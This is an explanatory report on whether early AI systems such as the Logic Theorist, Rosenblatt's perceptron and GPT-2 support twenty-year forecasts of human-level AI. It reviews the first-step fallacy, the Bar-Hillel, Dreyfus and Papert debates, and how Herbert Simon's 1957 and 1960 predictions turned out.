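# Can early AI systems be used to forecast human-level AI within twenty years?

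## What the question means

Since the 1950s, people have taken AI systems of no practical use as evidence that machines would match human intelligence within a generation or so. The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon designed in 1955 and 1956, could only prove theorems in elementary logic. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958, could learn to tell squares from circles but could not reliably name the object to the left of a square. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, could write a few paragraphs of fluent English on almost any subject but did not reliably keep its facts consistent from one paragraph to the next. In the 1960s Simon and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted human-level machines within a generation, and GPT-2 later became a starting point for measured trends in AI progress. This report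 asks how much anyone can justifiably infer from such systems about the next twenty years.

### Three early systems

The Logic Theorist worked on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its programmers gave it five axioms from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program searched for a chain of permitted steps connecting those axioms to a target theorem, sometimes working backward from the target to a simpler statement that would yield it. It could use each proven theorem in later proofs.

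The usual date of 1956 is slightly early. In January of that year, Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine, but *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager 2026) recounts that the 1956 version was a specification on paper, which its designers tested by having family members and students act as parts of the program. The famous result, proofs of 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, came from runs in 1957 on a computer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of the proofs was more elegant than the printed version. Most of the failures came when the program ran out of time or memory. Shrager has since run a 1963 recoding on a modern laptop, where it proved 16 of 23 theorems with a cap on effort. One theorem it failed to prove was that "if not P, then Q" implies "if not Q, then P".

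Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from examples and had no rules of inference. A grid of light-sensitive points fed a layer of "association units" through random connections. A unit gained strength whenever it was active, so the units that had responded to squares came to pull the machine's answer toward "square". Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a small perceptron, with 100 association units on each side of the choice, would classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85 after seeing 100 of each. Simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed the theory's main predictions. He opened the article, published in his laboratory's magazine in the summer of 1958, by announcing the imminent birth of a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control".

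His technical paper of that year is more sober. Rosenblatt (1958) concluded that the perceptron's abilities stop short of relations. The machine could learn to follow a fairly involved instruction to name the colour of a shape on the left and the form of a shape on the right. But "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it, and he thought that a system "more advanced in principle" would be needed for such tasks.

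GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It gained this ability through training, in which the program predicts the next word in a real text and a procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to make the correct word slightly more probable. Training repeats these steps billions of times.

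Model size is the number of parameters in a model, and the largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training text. It differs from FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures how fast a machine works. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare systems.

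### The terms of the prediction

An early system is one that shows a new ability but is too weak or unreliable for practical use. All three programs fit this definition. Human-level AI does the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superhuman AI clearly exceeds the best humans across that range, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. The forecast horizon is the time between making a prediction and the date it is about. With a twenty-year horizon, a prediction based on the perceptron in 1958 could be checked in 1978, and one based on GPT-2 in 2019 can be checked in 2039.

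Other writers define human-level AI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose prose was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, lists eight definitions in use, from doing "most economically valuable work" to automating AI research itself. Its own definition of "high-level machine intelligence" changes from machines that outperform humans at every task, in the summary, to machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a chapter later. A system could meet the second standard years before the first, and the dates researchers give in surveys shift by decades depending on the wording.

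Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. They note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A lag that long would last at least the full twenty years considered here. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 might both be right. The definition of human-level AI above concerns only when the capability first exists.

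### "Eventually" and "within twenty years"

The argument that AI will eventually reach human level is that human brains are physical things that do the work, machines have been getting better at parts of it, and nothing obvious prevents them from doing the rest. That argument may well be sound, but it would have been about as sound in 1956 as in 2019, so it doesn't help with dates. Forecasting human-level AI within twenty years also requires an estimate of the rate of progress. An early system can considerably strengthen the case that human-level AI is possible without improving that estimate. The Logic Theorist, for example, was good evidence that a machine could find a proof, but not of how fast machines would learn to do anything else.

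The two claims also differ in what they exclude. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) treats a prediction as something that "constrains our expectation of the future", so believing it changes the range of futures we expect. A prediction doesn't have to name a date. "If A happens, B will follow" counts, and so does "this will never work". But some impressive statements exclude very little. One of the paper's examples is an argument that universal intelligence is impossible because, mathematically, no algorithm can do better than average in every conceivable circumstance. This barely constrains the future, because the mathematical result still allows for a program that outperforms every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet.

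Their account suggests defining speculation as a claim about the future that rules out little or that nobody could check. "Machines will one day think" rules out little, since it is compatible with any number of years in which they do not. A forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, another of Armstrong and Sotala's examples, has a date but may be impossible to check, because a reader has to work out what would count as an Omega point. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 has a date and is much easier to check, though people can still argue over which version of the test he meant.

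Speculation in this sense can still be true. A claim that isn't speculative can also be worthless, since a year picked at random constrains expectations as tightly as a year from a careful model. Armstrong and Sotala point out that each condition a forecaster adds ("if investment holds up", "if no new obstacle appears") makes the prediction more likely to be true but lets it exclude less. So a forecast has to be precise, but it also needs good reasons for its date.

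### Why twenty years is a hard length

Twenty years is long enough for the methods to change several times. The Logic Theorist was written in IPL, a programming language its designers invented for it. By Shrager's account, IPL went through several versions in seven years and was out of use by the mid-1960s. To forecast GPT-2 twenty years ahead, someone in 1999 would have had to foresee the transformer, the network design it uses, which researchers at Google published only in 2017. A forecaster can often assume that the next system will resemble the last over two or three years, but a twenty-year forecast is largely about methods that nobody has thought of yet.

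Twenty years is also too long for anyone to get good at such forecasts through practice. A weather forecaster who predicts the next day's rain can check more than seven thousand predictions in twenty years, while a researcher who makes a twenty-year prediction can check one. Armstrong and Sotala, drawing on psychological studies, count feedback, preferably immediate, among the most important conditions for good expert judgment, and forecasts of human-level AI get almost none. Fourteen years later, Sarma and colleagues also object that experts may know AI systems intimately and still have no track record on this question. Forecasters can reduce the problem by breaking the prediction into nearer steps and checking those. Armstrong and Sotala credit a few with doing so, but found that a surprising number rely on feeling alone.

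Forecasters may favor twenty years for reasons unrelated to AI. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection of 95 dated predictions, 21 of the 62 by experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. One common explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence, which seems right, because a third of the predictions in one ten-year band is a modest cluster and Armstrong had to use his own judgment to reduce ranges and vague phrases to single years. The similarity between experts and non-experts is more troubling, because it suggests that expertise had little influence on the dates.

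### What the inference needs

Forecasting a date for human-level AI from an early system requires four things: a scale on which the system can be scored, a rate of progress along that scale, a reason to expect the rate to last, and a score that represents human level. The difficulty lies in justifying the numbers, since the arithmetic is simple. If the early system scores *s* and human level is a score of *h*, then reaching human level within twenty years requires an average gain of at least (*h* − *s*)/20 per year.

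It is easy to find a scale for an AI system's performance, but hard to find one that stays useful for the length of the forecast. The Logic Theorist can be scored by how many of 52 theorems it proved, and a modern system by its benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best systems scoring close to the maximum. A twenty-year forecast that uses such scores needs either a scale that takes much longer to saturate or a way to link many short-lived ones.

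Measuring a yearly rate of progress requires at least two systems from different dates. Rosenblatt's article relates accuracy to the number of association units, not to time. With 100 units on each side, accuracy would not exceed 0.887 even with unlimited practice, while more units would bring it closer to 1. To forecast a date from this, Rosenblatt would also have needed to know how many units engineers could add each year.

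Even if the rate of progress is known, it may not hold. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight, meaning new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Armstrong and Sotala's extreme example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous open problem. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend in computing power with some confidence, but to conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers are powerful enough, the forecaster must also show that only grind remains. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

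They propose testing a trend whose causes are unclear by imagining that history had gone somewhat differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They thought Moore's law depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of great catastrophes. AI progress may depend on more than that. Sarma and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that investment and improvement will continue, then list what could stop this, including technical plateaus, shortages of computing power, tighter credit and public backlash.

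The perceptron shows most clearly that a perfect score on an early system's task would not have meant human-level AI. Its accuracy on squares and circles could have approached 1, but by Rosenblatt's own analysis it would still have been unable to handle "left of". Adding units would not have made a perfect score equivalent to human-level performance. The Logic Theorist would also have fallen short of human level even if it had proved all 52 theorems.

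Some recent scales do define human level. Sarma and colleagues describe one, which Dan Hendrycks and others proposed in 2025, that divides intelligence into ten domains borrowed from psychology and sets 100 percent at the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, a successor of GPT-2 from March 2023, scores 27 percent, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 57 percent. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent early in 2029. A score of 100 percent is only a rough endpoint, because a well-educated adult cannot do the full range of human cognitive work, and the two scores alone are no reason to expect the line to continue. GPT-5's remaining gaps are concentrated in a few areas, including long-term memory, and the line holds only if those abilities arrive at the same pace as the earlier ones.

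## The argument from a first success, and the first-step fallacy

In a 1957 talk, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a history of AI forecasts, Herbert Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected their abilities to grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle the whole range of problems that human minds take on. To get from the first of these statements to the second, and to put a date on it, a forecaster needs four premises:

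1. The system does something that takes intelligence when people do it.
2. That ability lies on one scale with general intelligence.
3. The same methods, improved, will carry machines up the scale.
4. They will do so within the stated time.

The Logic Theorist satisfied the first premise, since proving theorems takes intelligence in people. The forecast depends on the other three: that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, that the same methods will move AI up that scale to human level, and that they will do so within twenty years. Critics have attacked all three, with varying success.

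### The box in the pen

The earliest of these attacks concerned machine translation. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who worked on it more than half his time. He visited most of the major American groups in autumn 1958, and estimated that by the end of that year the worldwide effort had grown to the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and three million dollars a year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) reported that early progress had left many researchers with a strong feeling that a working system was close. He thought this was an illusion. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make good sense of the output, but they had solved the simplest problems first, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed".

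In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and readers pick the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. Readers rely on knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, and no translation dictionary contained that information.

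Colleagues always answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same in the same circumstances.

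Bar-Hillel objected to the premise about methods. Translation researchers of the 1950s were compiling larger dictionaries, writing better grammatical rules and looking at neighboring words. He agreed that all of this would improve the output, but denied that any of it would lead to a machine knowing how big a toy box is.

Bar-Hillel also had an argument about timing. By his figures, a Russian sentence of twenty words, many of which have several English equivalents, has tens of thousands of possible combinations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 percent of the combinations, but that doesn't measure how much of the work is done, because the four unsettled words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a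 name he took from earlier writers. He expected the last fifth of the job to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few percent to remain impossible. A forecaster who plots the percentage solved against time and extends the line will therefore set the finishing date too early.

### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, extended this complaint about translation to AI as a whole. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's own 2012 definition, in which researchers commit the fallacy by believing that their very first program put them on a "continuum" leading to AI, and that even a trivial improvement to a program therefore brings the goal closer.

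One of Dreyfus's cases was Cog, a humanoid robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had built simple insect-like machines at MIT, set out with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others to give Cog speech, hand-eye coordination and many other abilities. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that the team had been making progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected. Dreyfus thought this answer assumed the point in dispute, that human intelligence lies on a continuum with insect intelligence. Years before, his brother Stuart, an engineer at RAND, had joked that such claims were like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a flight to the Moon.

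Taken literally, the joke leaves the premise of a single scale intact, because a monkey in a tree really is nearer to the Moon, and both can be placed on a scale of height. The monkey's problem is that trees end, so climbing better will not help, which is Bar-Hillel's objection to the methods. Dreyfus usually meant something more radical, that there may be no scale at all between a clever program and a mind. If he was right, there is no answer to how far AI has come or when human-level AI will arrive.

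### Chess as a test of the single scale

Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's recollection that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s saw great chess playing as "the core of human intellectual behavior". These scientists believed that a few deep principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other fields. People who play good chess can also hold a conversation and find a toy box, which gave the belief some basis in experience, but their skill at chess does not produce those other abilities. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that many brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

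A program can play chess without any such principles. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, and then scores the resulting positions. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gives 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in chess and 7 for checkers, so looking *n* moves ahead means examining 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. For six moves, that is 729 million and about 118,000. Early chess programs ran on computers too slow for this, so they considered only moves that a separate routine selected as plausible. Computers then became faster, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions.

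This way of playing needs an exact list of legal moves, a full view of the board and a rule that determines who has won. Ordinary conversation has none of these, so Deep Blue's skill was of no use there. Later programs generalized further. In 2017 the company DeepMind showed that a single learning method, AlphaZero, could master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But all three are board games with exact rules, so AlphaZero's success was wider but still within the same kind of problem.

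Skeptics misjudged chess as well. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* (White, 2019) summarizes a 1965 classification in which Dreyfus put chess and Go among the problems traditional AI could only partly handle. He thought a player has to grasp the whole situation before knowing which features matter. Dreyfus also wrote at the time that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of his articles was in press, Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus was right that skill at chess would not bring general intelligence, but he overestimated how much general intelligence chess required.

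### What is easy for people

The chess result is part of a wider pattern. In a 1988 passage that Mitchell quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that getting a computer to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers is comparatively easy, but giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is "difficult or impossible". Others have named this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for perhaps a billion years, so the human brain does both very well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

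If Moravec is right, a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, and this distorts the argument from a first success. Researchers like to announce results that would be impressive in a person, such as a proof or a won game, but some of these will be impressive only because people are bad at the task. The remaining work may include many tasks that nobody has thought to list because everyone can do them.

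The paradox is less helpful for predicting which tasks machines will master next. In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought high-quality automatic translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. New methods had changed which tasks were easy for them.

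Researchers still disagree about whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks modeled on intelligence tests implicitly assume something stable behind the scores, even though the evidence suggests otherwise. A forecaster can avoid this assumption by defining human level as competence across a wide range of tasks and checking each task separately. This definition answers Dreyfus's most radical objection because it gives progress a meaning. But it also rules out the inference that made the early argument attractive, from success at one task to success at the rest.

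### Papert's reply, and the question of what is missing

Even if progress is measured on a sound scale, the same methods may not keep working. They will do so only if all the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind" and none of it requires "insight."

Machine translation in 1960 needed both engineering work and new insight. Someone had to compile large dictionaries, build a reliable device for reading print and decide how to store inflected words. Bar-Hillel thought such work could soon make a partnership of machine and human editor commercially practical. But choosing the right meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen" required an insight that a larger dictionary would not help anyone reach. Both kinds of problem appeared as errors in the output, so a forecaster could not have told from an error count which kind remained.

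Papert's 1968 memo, a long and often rude reply to Dreyfus, distinguishes four kinds of obstacle. Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers come from gaps in current knowledge. Economic barriers arise when a project would take, say, a hundred years of programmers' labor or a memory that nobody will pay for. People barriers arise when too few talented people want to work on a problem. Overcoming a theory barrier requires insight, while money and effort can do much to reduce economic and people barriers. Papert accused Dreyfus of treating every failure as a sign of a Turing barrier.

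Dreyfus had noted that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block, and doubted that such a machine would ever be quick enough to play ping-pong. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change, and that they cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's paper was in press. Dreyfus had also argued that a computer betting on horses must leave out factors that might be decisive, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert pointed out that human bettors leave out factors too.

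Papert complained more generally that Dreyfus never considered quantities. Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some could play to some degree. He drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert also described the "unthinkable fallacy" of declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. He accused Dreyfus of it, but the criticism applies equally to Bar-Hillel's phrase "no existing or imaginable program".

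On the evidence available in 1968, Papert had the stronger argument. A small program's failure on a small computer is weak evidence that human-level AI will never arrive, just as its success is weak evidence that it will arrive soon. But his reply did not support an early date either, and he did not claim that it did. He thought that intelligence emerges from knowledge and operations on knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and money and people would be the main limits. This view assumed that enough steady work would produce intelligence, and the test of that assumption was whether such work could give machines common sense.

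### The commonsense knowledge problem

Dreyfus named common sense as the main obstacle to AI. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), he explained it with a story that the researcher Eugene Charniak had used to test language programs. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and "will make you take it back". Grammatically, "it" seems to refer to the kite Jack already has, but any four-year-old knows that the new kite will go back to the store. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing. But the rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have exceptions, such as when someone already has too many marbles.

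Marvin Minsky thought that a large but manageable stock of facts would solve the problem. Dreyfus put Minsky's estimate at about 100,000 facts in the 1998 lecture and at a few million in the 2007 article. He replied that storing the facts would be easier than identifying which of them mattered at a given moment. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts normally relevant to it. But before a program can use the birthday frame, it must recognize that the situation is a birthday. Dreyfus thought it would need another frame for that, and then another to choose that one. In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers avoided the difficulty by working in micro-worlds, artificial settings where the programmer decided in advance what could be relevant. They expected to extend the techniques to everyday life but did not manage to.

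McCarthy (1986) wrote in *Reply to Dreyfus's* that his research program on common sense had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958. Still, anyone in the 1960s who relied on hand-written knowledge to produce human-level AI within twenty years was wrong for roughly the reason Dreyfus gave. In 2021, Mitchell still described humanlike common sense as the frontier of AI research and wrote that no one yet knew how to give it to machines.

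The method that eventually worked resembles one that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from the *N* words on either side of it, if *N* was large enough. Bar-Hillel called this a prejudice, because the surrounding words are enough only for readers who are already intelligent. A language model also relies on surrounding words, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. People write about putting toys in playpens and pens in pockets, and a program that learns to predict such sentences picks up a good deal about relative sizes. Nobody has to write the universal encyclopedia or specify in advance which facts are relevant.

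Current chatbots choose the right meaning of "pen" and know which kite goes back to the store. That proves little by itself, since both examples have been in print for decades, along with their answers. Tests with many puzzles of the same form are better evidence. One is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which a pronoun's meaning depends on knowledge of the world. By 2020, the best language models were answering about 90 percent of a standard version correctly. Mitchell's warning about benchmarks applies even to these tests, since a program can find statistical shortcuts to the right answers without acquiring the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

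A later failure shows what such tests can miss. In January 2025, Bergstrom and West asked Google how much $50 an hour comes to in a year, and they report the result in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in their online course about language models. At forty hours a week for fifty-two weeks, the answer is $104,000. Google's AI summary gave an average of $67,254, with separate figures for "top earners" and the 25th percentile, drawn from a recruitment website. Anyone with common sense would see that a group of people who all earn $50 an hour and work the same hours cannot include top earners. The multiplication was easy, but the system used irrelevant figures, which is close to what Dreyfus would have predicted. However, this is a single example, chosen by critics from a product that summarizes web pages, so it doesn't show how often such failures happened.

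By 2026 the clearest remaining gap was in learning from experience. Dreyfus held that common sense is mostly a skill and only partly a body of facts. Small children know a great deal about water because they have played with it, and each encounter changes how they see the next. A language model can answer questions about water without having handled it. After training, it also keeps little from its conversations unless someone stores notes for it or trains it again. This fits the gap in GPT-5's long-term memory that Sarma and colleagues reported. Language models have largely overcome the problem of getting everyday facts into a machine and finding the relevant ones, but they have made less progress on the common sense that people acquire by acting in the world.

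Dreyfus had not ruled this outcome out. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992) conceded that the failure of AI built on rules and facts did not show that such AI was impossible. In an essay on the field's history, Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished researchers who relied on logic from those who relied on statistics and took the brain as their model. Language models belong to the statistical tradition, so their success refutes Bar-Hillel's claim about what was "imaginable" but not Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules. The obstacle was real and lasted some sixty years, three times the forecast horizon considered here. Researchers then overcame much of it through insight, in designing networks that could learn from raw text, and grind, in supplying them with text and computing power.

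### The charge against language models

Mitchell's 2021 paper was the best-known restatement of the objection before chatbots became popular. The first of the four fallacies she described is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had described IBM's Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward general AI. She was careful about the premise on methods, writing that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data would produce understanding or something more fundamental was missing.

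Some of the technologies she gave as examples of disappointment turned out to be delayed. She listed conversational companions among the promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. She also opened with failed predictions that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. By 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities. The forecasters were still wrong about the date, and the premise is about timing, but these goals were not as distant as the Moon is from a treetop.

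Bergstrom and West apply the charge directly to language models. They define the first-step fallacy as the idea that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress in the near future inevitable. Their definition is broader than Bar-Hillel's because it covers a run of improvements, which is stronger evidence than a single success. The claim that greater progress is inevitable is also easy to refute, because hardly any forecast can justify that much certainty. The specific limits they predict are the more interesting parts of their lesson.

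Some of these have already failed. The lesson opens with an imaginary optimist who admits that language models can't do math yet but insists that they will only get better. The optimist was soon proved right when, in July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, though of a familiar type. Bergstrom and West also advise that a narrow model trained on curated data will probably do better than a general one at any specific task, but Google DeepMind's two specialized mathematical systems had reached only the silver standard at the 2024 Olympiad.

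Their warning about "model collapse" has a firmer basis. When researchers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones, quality falls. In the lesson's example, computer-drawn digits grow blurred and alike over thirty rounds. Bergstrom and West compare this to photocopying a photocopy, and expect serious trouble as machine-written text fills the internet. The comparison is apt when each model learns only from the last one's output. But developers can keep the original human text in the mix, and in mathematics or programming they can check machine-written answers and discard the wrong ones before training on them. Bergstrom and West say only that the trouble will come "soon" and that models will improve "somewhat", so it is hard to say what result would prove them wrong.

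### First steps that did lead to the goal

The Wright brothers' first powered flight, at Kitty Hawk in December 1903, lasted twelve seconds. Papert used it to show how badly a casual observer can misjudge an early system. Most people who cheered or mocked the flight could not see the important advance, which was that the Wrights had made their aircraft unstable enough for a pilot to control, while earlier designers had tried to build inherently stable ones. Still, someone who watched the flight and predicted an Atlantic crossing within twenty years would have been right, because John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in June 1919.

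Someone who had watched the same flight and predicted that airplanes would reach the Moon would have been wrong, whatever the deadline, because wings need air. The Flyer was a first step toward crossing the ocean but, like the monkey climbing the tree, not toward reaching the Moon. Calling an argument a "first-step fallacy" therefore doesn't settle the case by itself. Anyone who does so has to say which goal is at issue and what stands in the way, as Bar-Hillel did with his example of the pen.

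In 1903 people knew enough physics to distinguish flying farther from leaving the atmosphere. Flying farther required more power, more fuel and a lighter structure, and engineers could work on each, whereas leaving the atmosphere required something other than a wing. Nobody in 1956 had a comparable theory of intelligence. The Logic Theorist's success didn't show whether proof search could be improved until it reached human-level AI or whether that would require a different method, so a date for human-level AI had to rest on other evidence.

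A first success still removes one reason for thinking a goal impossible. Bar-Hillel, a leading critic of the hopes for machine translation, granted that its early results had convinced many skeptics that it was "not just a wild idea", and he urged the agencies funding the research to use the existing methods with human editors. A first success also lets researchers find the next obstacles, which Papert considered the real purpose of the early experiments. Bar-Hillel could state the problem of the pen so exactly because people had by then spent several years trying to make machines translate.

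## How the predictions of the 1950s to 1970s turned out

The founders of AI gave dates for some of their predictions. Nearly all of those dates have passed, and most of the predictions failed, some by decades. But later writers have misquoted one of the most famous predictions, quoted another without its context, and compiled statistics on AI forecasts that contained a serious mistake. Anyone who wants to use the failures as evidence has to check what each forecaster said and which machines he had in mind.

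### Simon's ten-year predictions

Simon gave his talk about machines "that think, that learn, and that create" on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's members used mathematics to plan such things as factory schedules. Simon was also speaking for Newell, and they published the text jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They argued that operations research could handle only "well-structured" problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. Simon told the audience that researchers had begun to program computers for such problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a result.

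Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reprints his list. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed counterpoint that "a competent judge" had described to Simon as interesting. Only one item, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, had a clear practical use.

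From these systems, and from "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
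- Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The wording of the psychology prediction comes from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon's work. The blog's version ends with "qualitative statements", so almost any psychological theory would count.

By November 1967 the chess prediction had clearly failed. Greenblatt's program could beat amateurs like Dreyfus, but no program was close to the world champion, and Deep Blue's victory came forty years after the talk instead of the predicted ten. The theorem prediction took nearly as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s, but a person had proposed the conjecture, so the program arguably did not discover the theorem. The music prediction is hard to score because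 Simon did not say how many critics had to agree, and by his own account one competent judge already approved of the ILLIAC's music. Psychologists came to write many of their theories as programs, but never most of them.

The chess prediction was based on a program that Newell, Simon and Shaw had written themselves. A chess expert quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page had read their articles about the program when he heard the prediction. "I laughed, because I knew too much about chess," he recalled. He was right that no program would become champion within ten years. Although Simon knew how the program worked and how quickly it had been developed, the expert could better judge how far its play was from a champion's.

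Simon never accepted that the predictions had failed. According to Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), he said in a 1994 interview that all of them had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Forty years instead of ten gives 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so if Simon chose that factor himself in 1994, it was a far better forecast than the original. In 1998, when the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask where he had published the chess prediction, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

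His defense works for the claim that machines would eventually do these things, which many people in 1957 doubted, but not for the dates. An error by a factor of four matters a great deal over longer horizons, because a twenty-year forecast that is wrong by that factor comes true after eighty years.

### "Any work that a man can do"

The 1957 talk placed human-level AI in "a visible future" without giving a date. Simon gave a date in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Histories of AI often quote this sentence, usually without the paragraph around it.

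In that paragraph Simon was predicting which jobs people would have, and he expected there to be plenty. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. In an example of his that Langlois quotes, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation, so employers will use computers for the bookkeeping and people for the dictation, although computers are faster at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough ground, flexible handling of objects or dealing with other people.

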